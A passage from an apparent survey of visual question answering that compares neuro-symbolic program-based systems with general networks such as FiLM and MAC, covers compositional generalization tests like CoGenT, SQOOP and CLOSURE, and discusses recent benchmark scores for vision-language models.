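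Other faults are harder to repair. Suppose a scene has two red cubes and one is mostly hidden, so its proposal scores only 0.85. The scene parser drops it, the program counts one red cube, and no later step can correct the mistake. When Yi and colleagues tried the system on scenes from the game Minecraft, most of its wrong answers came from heavily hidden objects. The table for a CLEVR image takes less than 100 bytes, compared with at least 20,000 for the image features that an attention network stores, but the program cannot recover anything the table omits.

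The functions also limit which questions NS-VQA can answer. On human-written questions about CLEVR scenes, it reached 67.8 percent, barely above the module network's 66.6, though it needed far fewer training programs. It also can't answer a question about pushing the cube, which would require something like the motion simulations that some later video systems run.

### Learning "red" from questions and answers

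*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced NS-CL, a system that learns what "red" and "cube" mean from questions and answers, without attribute labels or annotated programs. NS-CL still uses an object detector trained on 4,000 scenes with a box around each object.

The vision part describes object *i* by a list of numbers, o_i. A small network, u_color, converts this list into a vector that represents the object's color. "Red" is a vector of the same length, v_red, which the system also learns. The closer the two vectors are in direction, the more likely the object is to be red:

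P(object i is red) = σ((cos(u_color(o_i), v_red) − γ)/τ)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The constant γ is the similarity at which the probability is one half, and τ controls how sharply it changes around that point. If γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.27. (The full formula has another term, through which the system learns that red is a color and not a shape.)

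The program represents a set of objects as a list of probabilities, which give each object in the scene its chance of being in the set. Filtering for red keeps the smaller of that probability and the probability that the object is red. Counting adds up the list, and checking whether the set contains any objects takes the largest probability.

Suppose that early in training the system has to answer "How many red things are there?" for the red cube, blue sphere and green cylinder. With invented probabilities, the calculation might be:

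| Object | In the set before | Probability of red | In the set after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cylinder | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Count | | | 0.6 |

The right answer is 1. A system that counted an object as red only if its probability was above 0.5 would return zero, even if the cube's probability rose to 0.41. The same increase raises the soft count from 0.60 to 0.61, so backpropagation can carry the error through the count and the filter to the vector for "red" and the cube's features.

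Raising the sphere's probability by 0.01 would improve the count just as much. The system needs other questions, such as "What color is the sphere?", to learn which object is red. Large scenes and long questions allow many more wrong ways to get closer to the right answer, which helps explain why Mao and colleagues trained the system on easy questions first. It started with scenes of three objects and questions like "What is the shape of the red object?" It then moved to questions about relations and finally to the full range of CLEVR questions, while the number of objects grew to ten. When the researchers used large scenes from the start, the vision part did no better than guessing, even on the simplest questions. When they did not order the questions by complexity, joint training of the vision part and the question parser failed to converge.

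The question parser has no correct programs to imitate, so at one stage of training the software tries every possible program and keeps those that give the right answer. Some of these programs misinterpret the question. For example, "the red thing left of the sphere" and "the red thing left of the cube" may be the same object in one scene, but they will be different objects in another. Over many scenes, the correct program gains the most weight.

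NS-CL scored 98.9 percent when trained on about a tenth of CLEVR's training images, compared with 99.2 percent when trained on all of them. The same cut in images lowered MAC from 98.9 to 67.3 percent and Mascharka and colleagues' module network from 99.1 to 54.2 percent. After training on short questions and scenes with fewer than six objects, NS-CL scored 98.8 percent on questions and scenes of every size. However, its question parser had already trained on the full dataset, so this experiment did not test whether it could write longer programs than it had trained on, which Johnson and colleagues' generator had failed to do.

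Soft sets help when an object's color is uncertain, but not when the detector misses the object, because an object without a box has no probability to adjust.

### Assigning errors on photographs

On CLEVR, these systems left almost no errors to explain. Photographs leave plenty, and a system that separates vision from reasoning makes it possible to measure what each contributes. Amizadeh and colleagues did this for GQA with their logical system, which also computes with probabilities but has nothing to learn in its reasoning steps. Its filter multiplies probabilities, and the probability that at least one object fits a description is

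1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_N)

where a_i is the probability that object *i* fits. Two objects with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.75, whereas NS-CL's rule of taking the largest number gives 0.5.

With the reasoning fixed, the researchers could change what went into it:

| Source of the scene | Source of the program | Accuracy on GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' scene graph | supplied with the question | 96% |
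| Features from an object detector | supplied with the question | 51.9% |
| Features from an object detector | learned question parser | 51.5% |

Replacing the scene graph with automatic vision lowered accuracy by about 44 points, while replacing the supplied programs with a parser's output lowered it by less than half a point. The 96 percent comes from a different portion of GQA, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. Parsing reduces accuracy so little here partly because software generated GQA's questions from patterns. Designers who have scene graphs and programs should run the same comparison and add the missing combination of a true scene graph with a learned parser.

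Amizadeh and colleagues also used their system to evaluate networks that do not separate vision from reasoning. They called a question easy if fixed logic could answer it from the detector's features, and hard if it could not. MAC answered 30.5 percent of the hard questions correctly, and LXMERT 38.4 percent. The researchers took these scores as a measure of how well each network's reasoning makes up for poor vision.

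That reading is too generous. Many hard questions are yes/no questions, on which a guess is often right, and on open questions the two networks scored only 18.1 and 25.3 percent. A network might also recognize something in the features that the logical system's vision network missed, which would be better vision, not better reasoning. The errors on easy questions are more informative. MAC answered 23.7 percent of these questions wrong and LXMERT 17.9 percent, although the features were evidently good enough for simple logic to answer them, apart from some lucky guesses.

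The researchers then let a small network adjust the logical system's probabilities according to the other words in the question. For example, if the features seldom reveal that a chair is broken, the network can raise the probability that one is broken when the question mentions a broken chair. Overall accuracy rose from 51.5 to 54.8 percent, but the entire gain came from yes/no questions. Errors on easy questions increased from 2.4 to 6.3 percent, and the answers became less consistent with each other. The system had begun to rely on language priors, which a designer who looked only at accuracy would have mistaken for better reasoning.

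### Programs written by language models

NS-VQA and NS-CL depend on a list of operations that someone has written in advance. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) acknowledge this drawback in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*. Python would allow loops and conditions, but passing an error back through them is hard because the number of possible results grows too quickly.

In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) avoided the difficulty by not training anything. Their system, VisProg, gives the language model GPT-3 a few example questions with hand-written programs, and GPT-3 writes a program for the new question without seeing the image. The program can call 20 modules. To answer whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people wearing helmets, it locates the people, crops the picture to one side of them, and uses ViLT, a question-answering network, to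 check whether that part contains a small truck. For GQA, the researchers needed only 31 hand-written programs. VisProg scored 2.7 points higher than ViLT alone.

In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) had a language model write Python directly. The model's instructions list the available functions, with descriptions and examples. To answer "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?", the program finds eight muffins and two children and divides. ViperGPT scored 48.1 percent on GQA, compared with 44.7 for BLIP-2, the vision-language model it uses to answer simple questions. Among the compared systems that were trained on GQA, the best scored 72.1.

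Writing programs had therefore made the reasoning more visible without making it much more accurate. Surís and colleagues wrote that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction", which is true of the division of eight by two but not of the calls to BLIP-2, whose answers are as hard to explain as before. The absence of training is also less complete than it sounds, since *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, a 2024 paper, points out that ViperGPT's instructions include several examples made for the particular dataset.

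Since vision models cause most of VisProg's errors, the obvious remedy is to train them on the task. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* describes a way to do so from final answers alone. VisProg normally keeps only the detector's most probable box. The new method keeps them all and adds up the results:

P(answer) = Σ_k P(answer | box k) · P(box k)

Suppose the question is whether the table is red, and the detector gives one box a 0.6 probability of being the table and another 0.4. If the probability of "yes" is 0.3 for the first box and 0.9 for the second, the total is 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54, so the answer is "yes". Using only the more likely box would have given "no". The sum also changes smoothly with these probabilities, so errors in the answer can be used to train the vision models. As with NS-CL, training starts with short programs and moves to longer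 ones.

This raised VisProg's accuracy from 51.0 to 54.7 percent on GQA and from 73.6 to 81.2 percent on NLVR2, the test with pairs of photographs. But substituting a newer vision model, without training, gave 56.3 percent on GQA. Training on final answers also brings back the risk that a vision model learns to produce useful outputs that no longer match its name.

### Extending the list of operations

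Language models can also write the operations themselves. Eiter and colleagues studied this with answer-set programming, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules and a solver works out what follows from them. In their version of CLEVR, the fact `obj(0,129,121,rubber,green,cube,small)` describes object 0, a small green rubber cube, and gives its position in the picture. One of the rules filters for green:

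`state(T+1,ID) :- filter_green(T), state(T,ID), has_color(ID,green).`

The sign `:-` means "if". An object is in the set after step T if that step filters for green, the object was in the set before, and the object is green. The complete program has 72 rules for CLEVR and 60 for GQA.

The researchers removed all the rules that mention one operation and gave a language model the remaining rules and up to ten example questions. The model proposed replacements, and the solver tested whether each had valid syntax, produced the right answer to the current example, and produced the right answers to earlier examples. The model could revise a rule that failed either of the first two tests. One faulty rule, meant to check any attribute of an object, required the object to be burnt.

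The table gives average accuracy after the models had replaced the missing rules, in percent. CLEGR-V asks about pictures of transit maps.

| Language model | CLEVR | GQA | CLEGR-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.4 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 98.0 | 99.5 | 88.5 |
| Mistral Large | 98.7 | 99.0 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.1 | 88.5 | 86.8 |

Transit maps were harder because operations such as finding the shortest path require recursive rules. GPT-4o also made no errors in the test when adding an operation that GQA lacks, counting objects of a given kind.

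These figures are not comparable with ordinary GQA scores, because the solver received correct scene graphs and programs. Amizadeh and colleagues' results show that better rules would raise accuracy very little with automatic vision. The researchers also started with rules already known to be complete, so there was always a right answer to recover. The experiment does show that a designer who needs another operation can get a usable draft of the rule from a few examples, and can read and test it before relying on it.

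Other recent systems drop the fixed list. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) cites PyVision and OpenThinkImg, both from 2025, in which a model writes new Python tools for each question. It warns that such code can hide the geometry of a scene inside variables and loops. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) instead has the model write formal programs about sets of objects, so that people can verify the steps.

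Free-form code has nevertheless become very effective. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) compares coding agents with video-generation models on tasks that provide a picture and an instruction and require a video of the solution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.923, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 0.894 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.893, all more than 0.22 above the best video model. GLM-5, the best open-weight coding agent, scored only 0.572, so the approach depends heavily on the model that writes the program.

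The same study distinguishes programs that search the image for what they need from programs that calculate with values the model has typed in. In the second kind, the model reads those values from the image before the code runs. If it writes that a cube is 40 pixels from the edge when the distance is 60, every calculation may be correct and the answer still wrong, and a person can find the error only by measuring the picture.

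## Choosing between built-in modules and general-purpose networks

Module networks and symbolic programs both divide a question into steps that a designer named in advance. The alternative is to train one network on images, questions and answers and let it learn its own steps. In 2016, the best ordinary network on CLEVR scored about 70 percent, compared with 92.6 percent for humans. By early 2018, three networks without programs had passed the human score.

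### Three networks that did well without programs

The relation network, which Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) described in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, compares everything in a picture with everything else. For objects o₁ to o_n and an encoded question q, it computes

answer = f( Σ_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q) )

Both f and g are small networks. g takes two objects and the question, and outputs a list of numbers that can represent how the objects are related. The model adds these lists over all pairs, and f turns the total into an answer. With the red cube, blue sphere and green cylinder, g runs nine times, counting both orders and each object paired with itself. If the question is whether the cube and the sphere have the same color, g could output large numbers for that pair and numbers near zero for the others. The same g handles every pair, so what it learns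 from comparing a cube with a sphere can carry over to any two objects.

The relation network takes an image as input rather than a list of objects, so Santoro and colleagues treat each square in a grid of image features as an object and label it with its position. A square may contain a whole cube, part of one, or just the table. An 8-by-8 grid has 64 squares, which gives the network 4,096 pairs to process, and doubling the grid's width and height multiplies the pairs by 16. The network scored 95.5 percent on CLEVR overall and 97.1 percent on questions that compare attributes, where the best network of 2016 had done little better than chance.

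FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, has no special machinery for comparing objects. It uses an ordinary image network, which produces feature maps, grids of numbers that mark where some visual pattern occurs. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, let the question adjust each map F_c:

FiLM(F_c) = γ_c · F_c + β_c

A second network calculates the scale γ_c and the shift β_c from the question. Suppose a map has the value 0.9 at the red cube and 0.1 everywhere else. For a question about red things, γ might be 2 and β −0.5, which gives 1.3 at the cube and −0.3 elsewhere. The next step sets negative numbers to zero, so only the cube is left. For a question unrelated to red, γ could be 0, which switches the map off. The model has four blocks of 128 maps, each with one γ and one β, so the question affects the image network only through these 1,024 numbers.

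FiLM scored 97.7 percent. When Perez and colleagues replaced every γ in the trained model with its average over the training set, accuracy fell by 65 points, compared with only one point when they did the same to β. The model evidently answered mainly by turning feature maps up, down or off.

MAC, which the GQA results have already mentioned, works in steps. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, built it from a chain of 12 identical cells, each with three parts:

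- The control unit chooses which words of the question to work on next, by taking a weighted average of the word vectors.
- The read unit uses those words and the result so far to take a weighted average over the squares of the image.
- The write unit combines what the read unit found with the previous result and stores it in memory.

For "What color is the thing left of the sphere?", one cell might attend to "sphere" and store the sphere's features. The next might attend to "left of", use the stored features to find the cube, and store the cube's features. Within a cell, the words determine where the read unit attends and how much of the old memory stays, but they never mix directly with the image features. MAC scored 98.9 percent. When Hudson and Manning merged control and memory into one, accuracy fell to 93.8 percent, and with a tenth of the training data the merged version scored 20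 points lower than the original.

Johnson and colleagues' module network scored 96.9 percent using 700,000 annotated programs, and FiLM and MAC scored higher without any. A system therefore does not need modules or programs to answer CLEVR's questions. These results do not show that structure is useless, since the relation network has pairwise comparison built in and MAC has a sequence of steps. FiLM is the best evidence for general-purpose networks because it has the least structure of this kind.

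CLEVR is also a narrow test. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) points out that, apart from its position, a CLEVR object carries less than 7 bits of relevant information (there are 96 kinds of object, which is about 6.6 bits), and doubts that the relation network's results transfer to real images. More importantly, CLEVR's training and test questions come from the same 90 families. A network can score 99 percent on the test questions and still fail on new combinations of familiar parts.

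### New combinations of color and shape

Compositional generalization means correctly handling new combinations of parts that a system has seen separately in training. Johnson and colleagues' CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR, tests for it under two conditions. In condition A, cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are one of the other four colors. Condition B swaps these two sets of colors. Spheres can be any of the eight colors in both conditions. Researchers train a system on condition A and test it on both.

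The 2016 attention network identified the color of cubes and cylinders 85 percent of the time in condition A but only 51 percent in condition B. Its accuracy on the color of spheres hardly changed, so the new pictures were not harder in general. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell only from 90 to 81 percent. The network had seen metal cubes and red metal objects in training, which was apparently enough for it to recognize the metal in a red metal cube.

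Johnson and colleagues repeated the test in 2017 with their program generator and modules, and then trained the system further on 30,000 questions about 3,000 pictures from condition B. Perez and colleagues did the same with FiLM. The figures are percentages for all questions:

| | Trained on A, tested on A | Trained on A, tested on B | After further training on B, tested on A | After further training on B, tested on B |
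|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Program generator and modules | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |

On CoGenT's questions about an object's color or shape, the modules did no better than the attention network. Johnson and colleagues explained that training without red cubes does not push a model to learn that "red" refers to a color and not a shape. Rearranging a program's steps does not help, because CoGenT's questions need no new arrangement and the error occurs within a single step.

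Further training raised the module network's score on B to 92.7 percent but lowered its score on A to 76.1 percent, nearly swapping the two scores. The network seems to have replaced one set of color-shape pairings with the other, without learning to separate color from shape. Johnson and colleagues thought that training on both conditions together would probably reduce the drop on A. Reports of scores after further training should also include the score on the old condition.

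Perez and colleagues found signs that FiLM had partly separated color and shape. For "How many cyan cubes are there?", they took the γ and β values for the same question about cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. The model then counted the cyan cubes correctly. This method could be applied to about a third of the questions in condition B, and it raised accuracy on them from 71.5 to 80.7 percent without further training. The image network could therefore extract more information about cyan cubes than it did with the γ and β values the question network normally produced.

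Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj conclude from later work that more program supervision, training methods that separate attributes, and added data reduce failures on CoGenT but do not eliminate them. Two symbolic systems nearly eliminated them: NS-VQA, once its shape network received grayscale images, and Mao and colleagues' NS-CL, which scored 98.9 percent on condition B. However, Mao and colleagues used color and shape networks that they had trained beforehand and kept fixed. They note that a system that learns color and shape from condition A alone tells shapes apart by color, as NS-VQA originally did. Both fixes depended on a designer who knew which attributes to keep apart, and neither came from running a program.

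### Which module layouts generalize

CoGenT changes the pictures. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) instead tests new combinations of words, using a deliberately simple dataset called SQOOP. Each picture has five scattered letters and digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

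In the hardest version, each character that comes first in a training question is paired with only one other character. The training set might include questions about whether an A is left of a B but none about whether an A is left of a C. It contains 144 different questions, and the test set contains the other 4,896. Easier versions allow 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners. All versions have a million training examples, so a version with fewer partners has more pictures per question.

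Both characters in a question are always in the picture. If the question asks whether A is left of B, the picture also has another character to the right of A and another to the left of B, so a network cannot answer just by checking whether A has anything to its right.

The module networks use three modules, one for each character and one for the relation, connected in different ways. In the tree layout, the two character modules process the image separately, and the relation module combines their outputs. In the chain layout, the image passes through the three modules in turn.

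The tree was nearly perfect even when each character had only one partner in training, while the chain did barely better than guessing. The chain had little trouble when training covered all pairs, so an ordinary test would have made the two layouts look equally good. The tree probably did better because its character modules never receive each other's output. In the chain, the second module receives the first module's output, and if A always comes with B, it can learn a response to the pair.

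FiLM had an error rate of 34.7 percent with one partner, and MAC had an error rate of 13.7 percent. The relation network did not learn the task in any version. MAC's figure is an average over training runs that differed widely. In 3 of 15 runs its error rate was only about 0.5 percent, and in those runs it had learned to assign each character's name to a different cell. A designer who trained MAC only once could have concluded either that it can learn the task or that it can't, so comparisons like this need several runs.

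These module networks had the advantage that the researchers chose the layout and assigned the words. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) makes the same point about its own SQOOP results and says that they do not allow a direct comparison with networks like MAC. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore also tried having the network learn one of these choices. In some runs it had to choose between tree and chain, starting from a given probability of the tree. In others it kept the tree but had to learn which word belonged to which module. The table gives the percentage of errors on unseen pairs:

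| | One partner | 18 partners |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 13.7 | 0.5 |
| Learned layout, tree starts at 10% | 31.9 | 4.0 |
| Learned layout, tree starts at 50% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Learned layout, tree starts at 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tree layout, learned word assignment | 27.2 | 0.2 |

The layout results are for the kind of module that Johnson and colleagues had used. With one partner and a starting probability of 10 percent for the right layout, the network stayed with the chain. Even 10 percent is generous, because longer questions have far more than two possible layouts. The network failed badly at learning the word assignment with one partner, but with two partners, 9 of 10 runs were almost perfect, compared with 1 of 10 for MAC. Modules thus helped most when someone had already chosen the right layout, since a network that had to find it often failed when the layout mattered most.

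### Known words in new kinds of questions

Every SQOOP question has the same form, whereas *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) takes systems trained on CLEVR and tests them on new forms of question built from familiar phrases. CLEVR uses phrases like "the same size as the cube" only in certain places. For example, it uses "and" or "or" to join phrases like "left of the cube" to another description, but never does this with the "same" phrases. CLOSURE puts the "same" phrases where CLEVR has only the spatial ones. Its seven tests have 3,600 questions each and use ordinary CLEVR pictures.

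The table shows accuracy, in percent, on four of the seven tests. The last two columns are for modules that received the correct program for each question.

| Example of the new form | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | 2017 modules | 2017 modules, correct program | Vector modules, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the thing left of the ball and the same size as the cube? | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
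| How many things are balls or the same size as the cube? | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 34.1 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| Is the other thing of the cube's size the same color as the ball? | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| Is anything behind the cube that is the same color as the ball? | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 98.7 |

NS-VQA's Python functions can run any valid program, so its score of 33.3 percent on "and" questions comes from its question parser, which wrote the wrong programs. NS-VQA's scores also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points on the "or" questions in the table. A symbolic executor handles new combinations perfectly only if the parser writes programs that contain them, and a neural parser trained on the old combinations may not.

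The 2017 modules did poorly for another reason. Even with the correct program, they answered only 44.8 percent of these "or" questions correctly, although they were designed to be rearranged. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected the grids of 25,088 numbers that these modules pass on. They designed vector modules that pass on one short list of numbers instead and receive the image again at every step. These did almost as well on most new question forms as on similar CLEVR questions, with "and" questions the main exception.

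The same kind of module that failed on CLOSURE had succeeded on SQOOP when arranged in a tree, and Bahdanau and colleagues did not determine why. One difference is that each module keeps the same position in the tree in SQOOP, while CLOSURE questions require modules in new positions.

The researchers then added 36 examples of each new form, or 252 examples, to the training data. With programs supplied for these examples, NS-VQA scored 100 percent on all seven tests. Without them, it scored over 99 percent on six tests but only 51.2 percent on the "and" questions, because it searched for programs at random and almost never tried the right ones. MAC, which needs no programs, rose from 63.7 to 93.0 percent on the "and" questions but reached only 80.7 percent on the comparison questions in the table.

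Designers can test a modular system the same way, by running it a second time with the correct programs supplied. If the score rises sharply, the parser caused the errors, and if it stays low, the modules did.

### When each design is the better choice

Built-in modules help most clearly when training data are scarce. NS-CL lost almost no accuracy when trained on a tenth of CLEVR's training images, while MAC's accuracy fell to 67.3 percent. Hudson and Manning had reported 85.5 percent for MAC on a tenth of the data, but they sampled questions instead of images. CLEVR has ten training questions per image, so a random tenth of the questions still covers about 65 percent of the images. MAC's accuracy apparently depends more on the number of different images than on the number of questions.

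In Hudson and Manning's comparison, Johnson and colleagues' module network scored no more than 55 percent when trained on that tenth of the data, about as low as FiLM. Unlike NS-CL, the module network had to learn its operations, so the saving in data comes mostly from programming the operations rather than from dividing a network into modules.

A programmed system can also learn a new word quickly. Mao and colleagues trained several systems on scenes without purple objects, then gave them 100 images with purple objects. NS-CL reached 93.9 percent on questions about scenes with purple objects, 4.6 points higher than Johnson and colleagues' modules. All the systems had a question parser trained on all of CLEVR, so they only had to learn what purple looks like.

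Explicit steps are also preferable when someone needs to find out why an answer was wrong. In NS-VQA, a person can read the table of objects and the program and see which is wrong. MAC's attention can be displayed too, and Hudson and Manning show examples in which it moves from a green ball to a red cylinder and then to a yellow one, as the question requires. But selected examples are weaker evidence than a measurement over many questions, like the one that revealed unfaithful modules on photographs.

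General-purpose networks do better when people ask whatever they like. The table compares systems on CLEVR-Humans, the questions that crowd workers wrote about CLEVR pictures:

| | Annotated programs | CLEVR | Human questions, before training on them | Human questions, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program generator and modules | 18,000 | 95.4% | 54.0% | 66.6% |
| FiLM | none | 97.7% | 56.6% | 75.9% |
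| MAC | none | 98.9% | 57.4% | 81.5% |

Before training on human-written questions, FiLM, MAC and the module network were within four points of each other. Training on the same set of about 18,000 questions improved MAC by 24 points and the module network by less than 13. Perez and colleagues attribute FiLM's lead over the module network to its freedom to adjust features in new ways, whereas the module network has only a fixed set of functions. After the training, FiLM could answer some questions about reflections and partly hidden objects, for which CLEVR has no function.

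This flexibility had limits. One worker asked which shape would be most common if all the cubes were removed. The correct answer was "sphere", but FiLM answered "rubber", which is a material. Answering the question requires changing the scene before counting, and neither CLEVR's functions nor its training questions include such a change.

Programmed operations are the safer choice when there is a fixed list of question types and a few thousand labeled scenes. A general-purpose network is likely to do better when the questions are varied and there are plenty of answers to learn from, provided its training covers enough combinations.

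### Whether scale has closed the gap

Current vision models train on far more images than any of these networks did, which could make new combinations rare or teach models to handle them. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data separately from the number of combinations it covered, and found that generalization depended on the data's diversity, not merely its volume. Earlier results on SQOOP were consistent with this, since errors fell as the number of partners rose even though all the training sets were the same size.

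With more combinations in training, the networks came to represent an object as a sum, so that the vector for a red cube was roughly a vector for "red" plus one for "cube". Such a representation makes new combinations easy. A network that knows red cubes, blue cubes and blue cylinders can get the vector for a red cylinder as

red cylinder = red cube − blue cube + blue cylinder

because "cube" and "blue" cancel out. Perez and colleagues' calculation for cyan cubes relied on the same kind of sum. Uselis and colleagues prove that a network with this structure can generalize perfectly from a few combinations. They also tested DINO and CLIP, two widely used pretrained vision models, which did better than chance but made errors, so the structure was probably only partly there. For someone collecting training data, a picture of a new combination is worth more than another picture of an old one.

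For standard image networks, too, a high score on an ordinary test doesn't guarantee good performance on different kinds of images. In one set of CLEVR experiments in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), ten network configurations all averaged 100 percent on validation images like those they had trained on, but between 25 and 99 percent on images from outside that distribution. The pretrained versions of three designs each did worse than the same design trained from scratch, though results varied so much between runs that the differences may be partly due to chance.

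Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) presents a new training method and tests it on CoGenT, ten years after the test appeared. *COGITAO* (2025) argues that visual tests of compositional generalization are less flexible and narrower in scope than those for language. CoGenT is a poor test of a VLM trained on the web, because its training data almost certainly includes both red cubes and red cylinders. Test designers who do not control the training data cannot be sure that any ordinary combination is new to the model, so they have to use invented objects or words.

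Scaling has also not stopped models from losing accuracy when a picture is divided up. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) cut 93 scenes into layers, each with one object or the background in its original position, and asked 13 VLMs 300 questions about them. When the models received all the layers as separate images, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 65.6 to 44.3 percent and GPT-5.6-Luna's from 69.3 to 64.2 percent. Models could also do worse with only the layers a person would need to answer the question than with the whole picture. The objects and questions were ordinary, so the study did not test new combinations. But systems like VisProg, which crop a picture and pass the piece to another model, may lose accuracy at that step even when the program is correct.

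## Interpreting current models' scores on still images

The leading laboratories no longer report scores on VQA v2, GQA or CLEVR when presenting their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the release announcement of November 9, lists vision among the improvements. But only one of the 14 tests in the results table on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, is mainly about still images. That test, Chartography, is about reading charts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4 percent on it, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 72.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.0. The table has no score for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The headline results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cover computer use, browsing, programming and science.

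The table gives no margins of error, so the order of the top three means little. If Chartography had 1,000 questions, random sampling of questions alone would give each score a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gain over Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 44.8 percent, is far too large to be due to chance.

Independent testers still use MMMU, a benchmark of college-level exam questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 89.3 percent for that model on June 9, 2026, the highest on its list at the time. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released that July, led all models on the related MMMU-Pro. But an MMMU score near 90 percent is weak evidence of good vision, because only 15.7 percent of the questions remained after Yuan and colleagues removed those that were faulty, easy or answerable from the text alone.

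The tests they filtered did not include VQA v2, GQA or CLEVR. Recent scores on these three tend to come from research on small open models and depend heavily on the questions asked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got nearly all of VLM-UQBench's CLEVR counting questions right. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) joined two of CLEVR's own counting questions into one, for example by asking for the difference between the two counts, and the same model scored 37.5 percent.

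Two newer tests show larger gaps between models and people. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, used puzzles like those in nonverbal intelligence tests. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) introduced VisReason, 1,505 questions that include spotting differences, reading game boards and working out where a photograph was taken. The table gives the best score on each test, in percent:

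| Test | Date | Best model tested | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRIQ, abstract puzzles | 2026, July or later | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9 | 90.3 |
| VRIQ, realistic puzzles | 2026, July or later | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2 | 97.7 |
| VisReason | 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5 | 71.4 |

All three models are older than those in Anthropic's table, and Gemini 3 Pro ran at low reasoning effort to save money, so the scores are weak evidence of what the newest models can do. VisReason's scoring also makes some tasks harder than they sound. In spot-the-difference questions, a model has to draw a box around each difference, and the box counts only if it overlaps the correct one closely enough. Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.8 percent on these questions and people scored 77.4 percent, but a model that noticed a difference and placed the box badly got no credit.

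### Saturation

A test is saturated when strong models all score too close to the highest attainable score for it to rank them. OpenAI uses the word for GPT-6 Astra's 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of hard mathematics problems. Yuan and colleagues call a single question saturated if 12 models of very different strength average more than 90 percent on it. They found that 49.7 percent of the questions they examined were saturated.

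Saturation does not prove that models have mastered the ability a test is named after, as the failures on CLOSURE showed for CLEVR.

A saturated test can still serve as a regression check, which developers run after every change to see whether they have broken something that used to work. Suppose a developer changes how images are shrunk before they reach the model, and the score on simple counting questions falls from 99 to 95 percent. The change has probably broken something. Such a drop is easier to detect when scores are high because the standard error is smaller. On 1,000 questions, it is about 0.3 points for a score of 99 percent, compared with 1.6 points for a score of 50 percent.

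The developer should also compare the answers question by question, because a rising score can hide new errors. Wang and colleagues used their own method to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their paired counting questions. The model's accuracy rose from 37.5 to 95.4 percent, but it missed 3 percent of the questions it had answered correctly before training.

### Abstract puzzles and 3D objects

VRIQ has 1,391 puzzles of five kinds, such as choosing the next figure in a sequence or recognizing a rotated figure. Each kind comes in an abstract version, made of geometric shapes, and a realistic version, made of everyday objects and scenes. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested 21 models. They counted three as frontier models, meaning the most capable recent model they had tested from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The figures are percentages:

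| | Abstract, all kinds | Abstract, rotation | Abstract, 3D | Realistic, all kinds | Realistic, rotation | Realistic, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 17 other models | 26.8 | 25.8 | 28.1 | 41.3 | 35.2 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.3 | 55.1 | 35.2 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0 | 76.8 | 23.8 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 50.5 |
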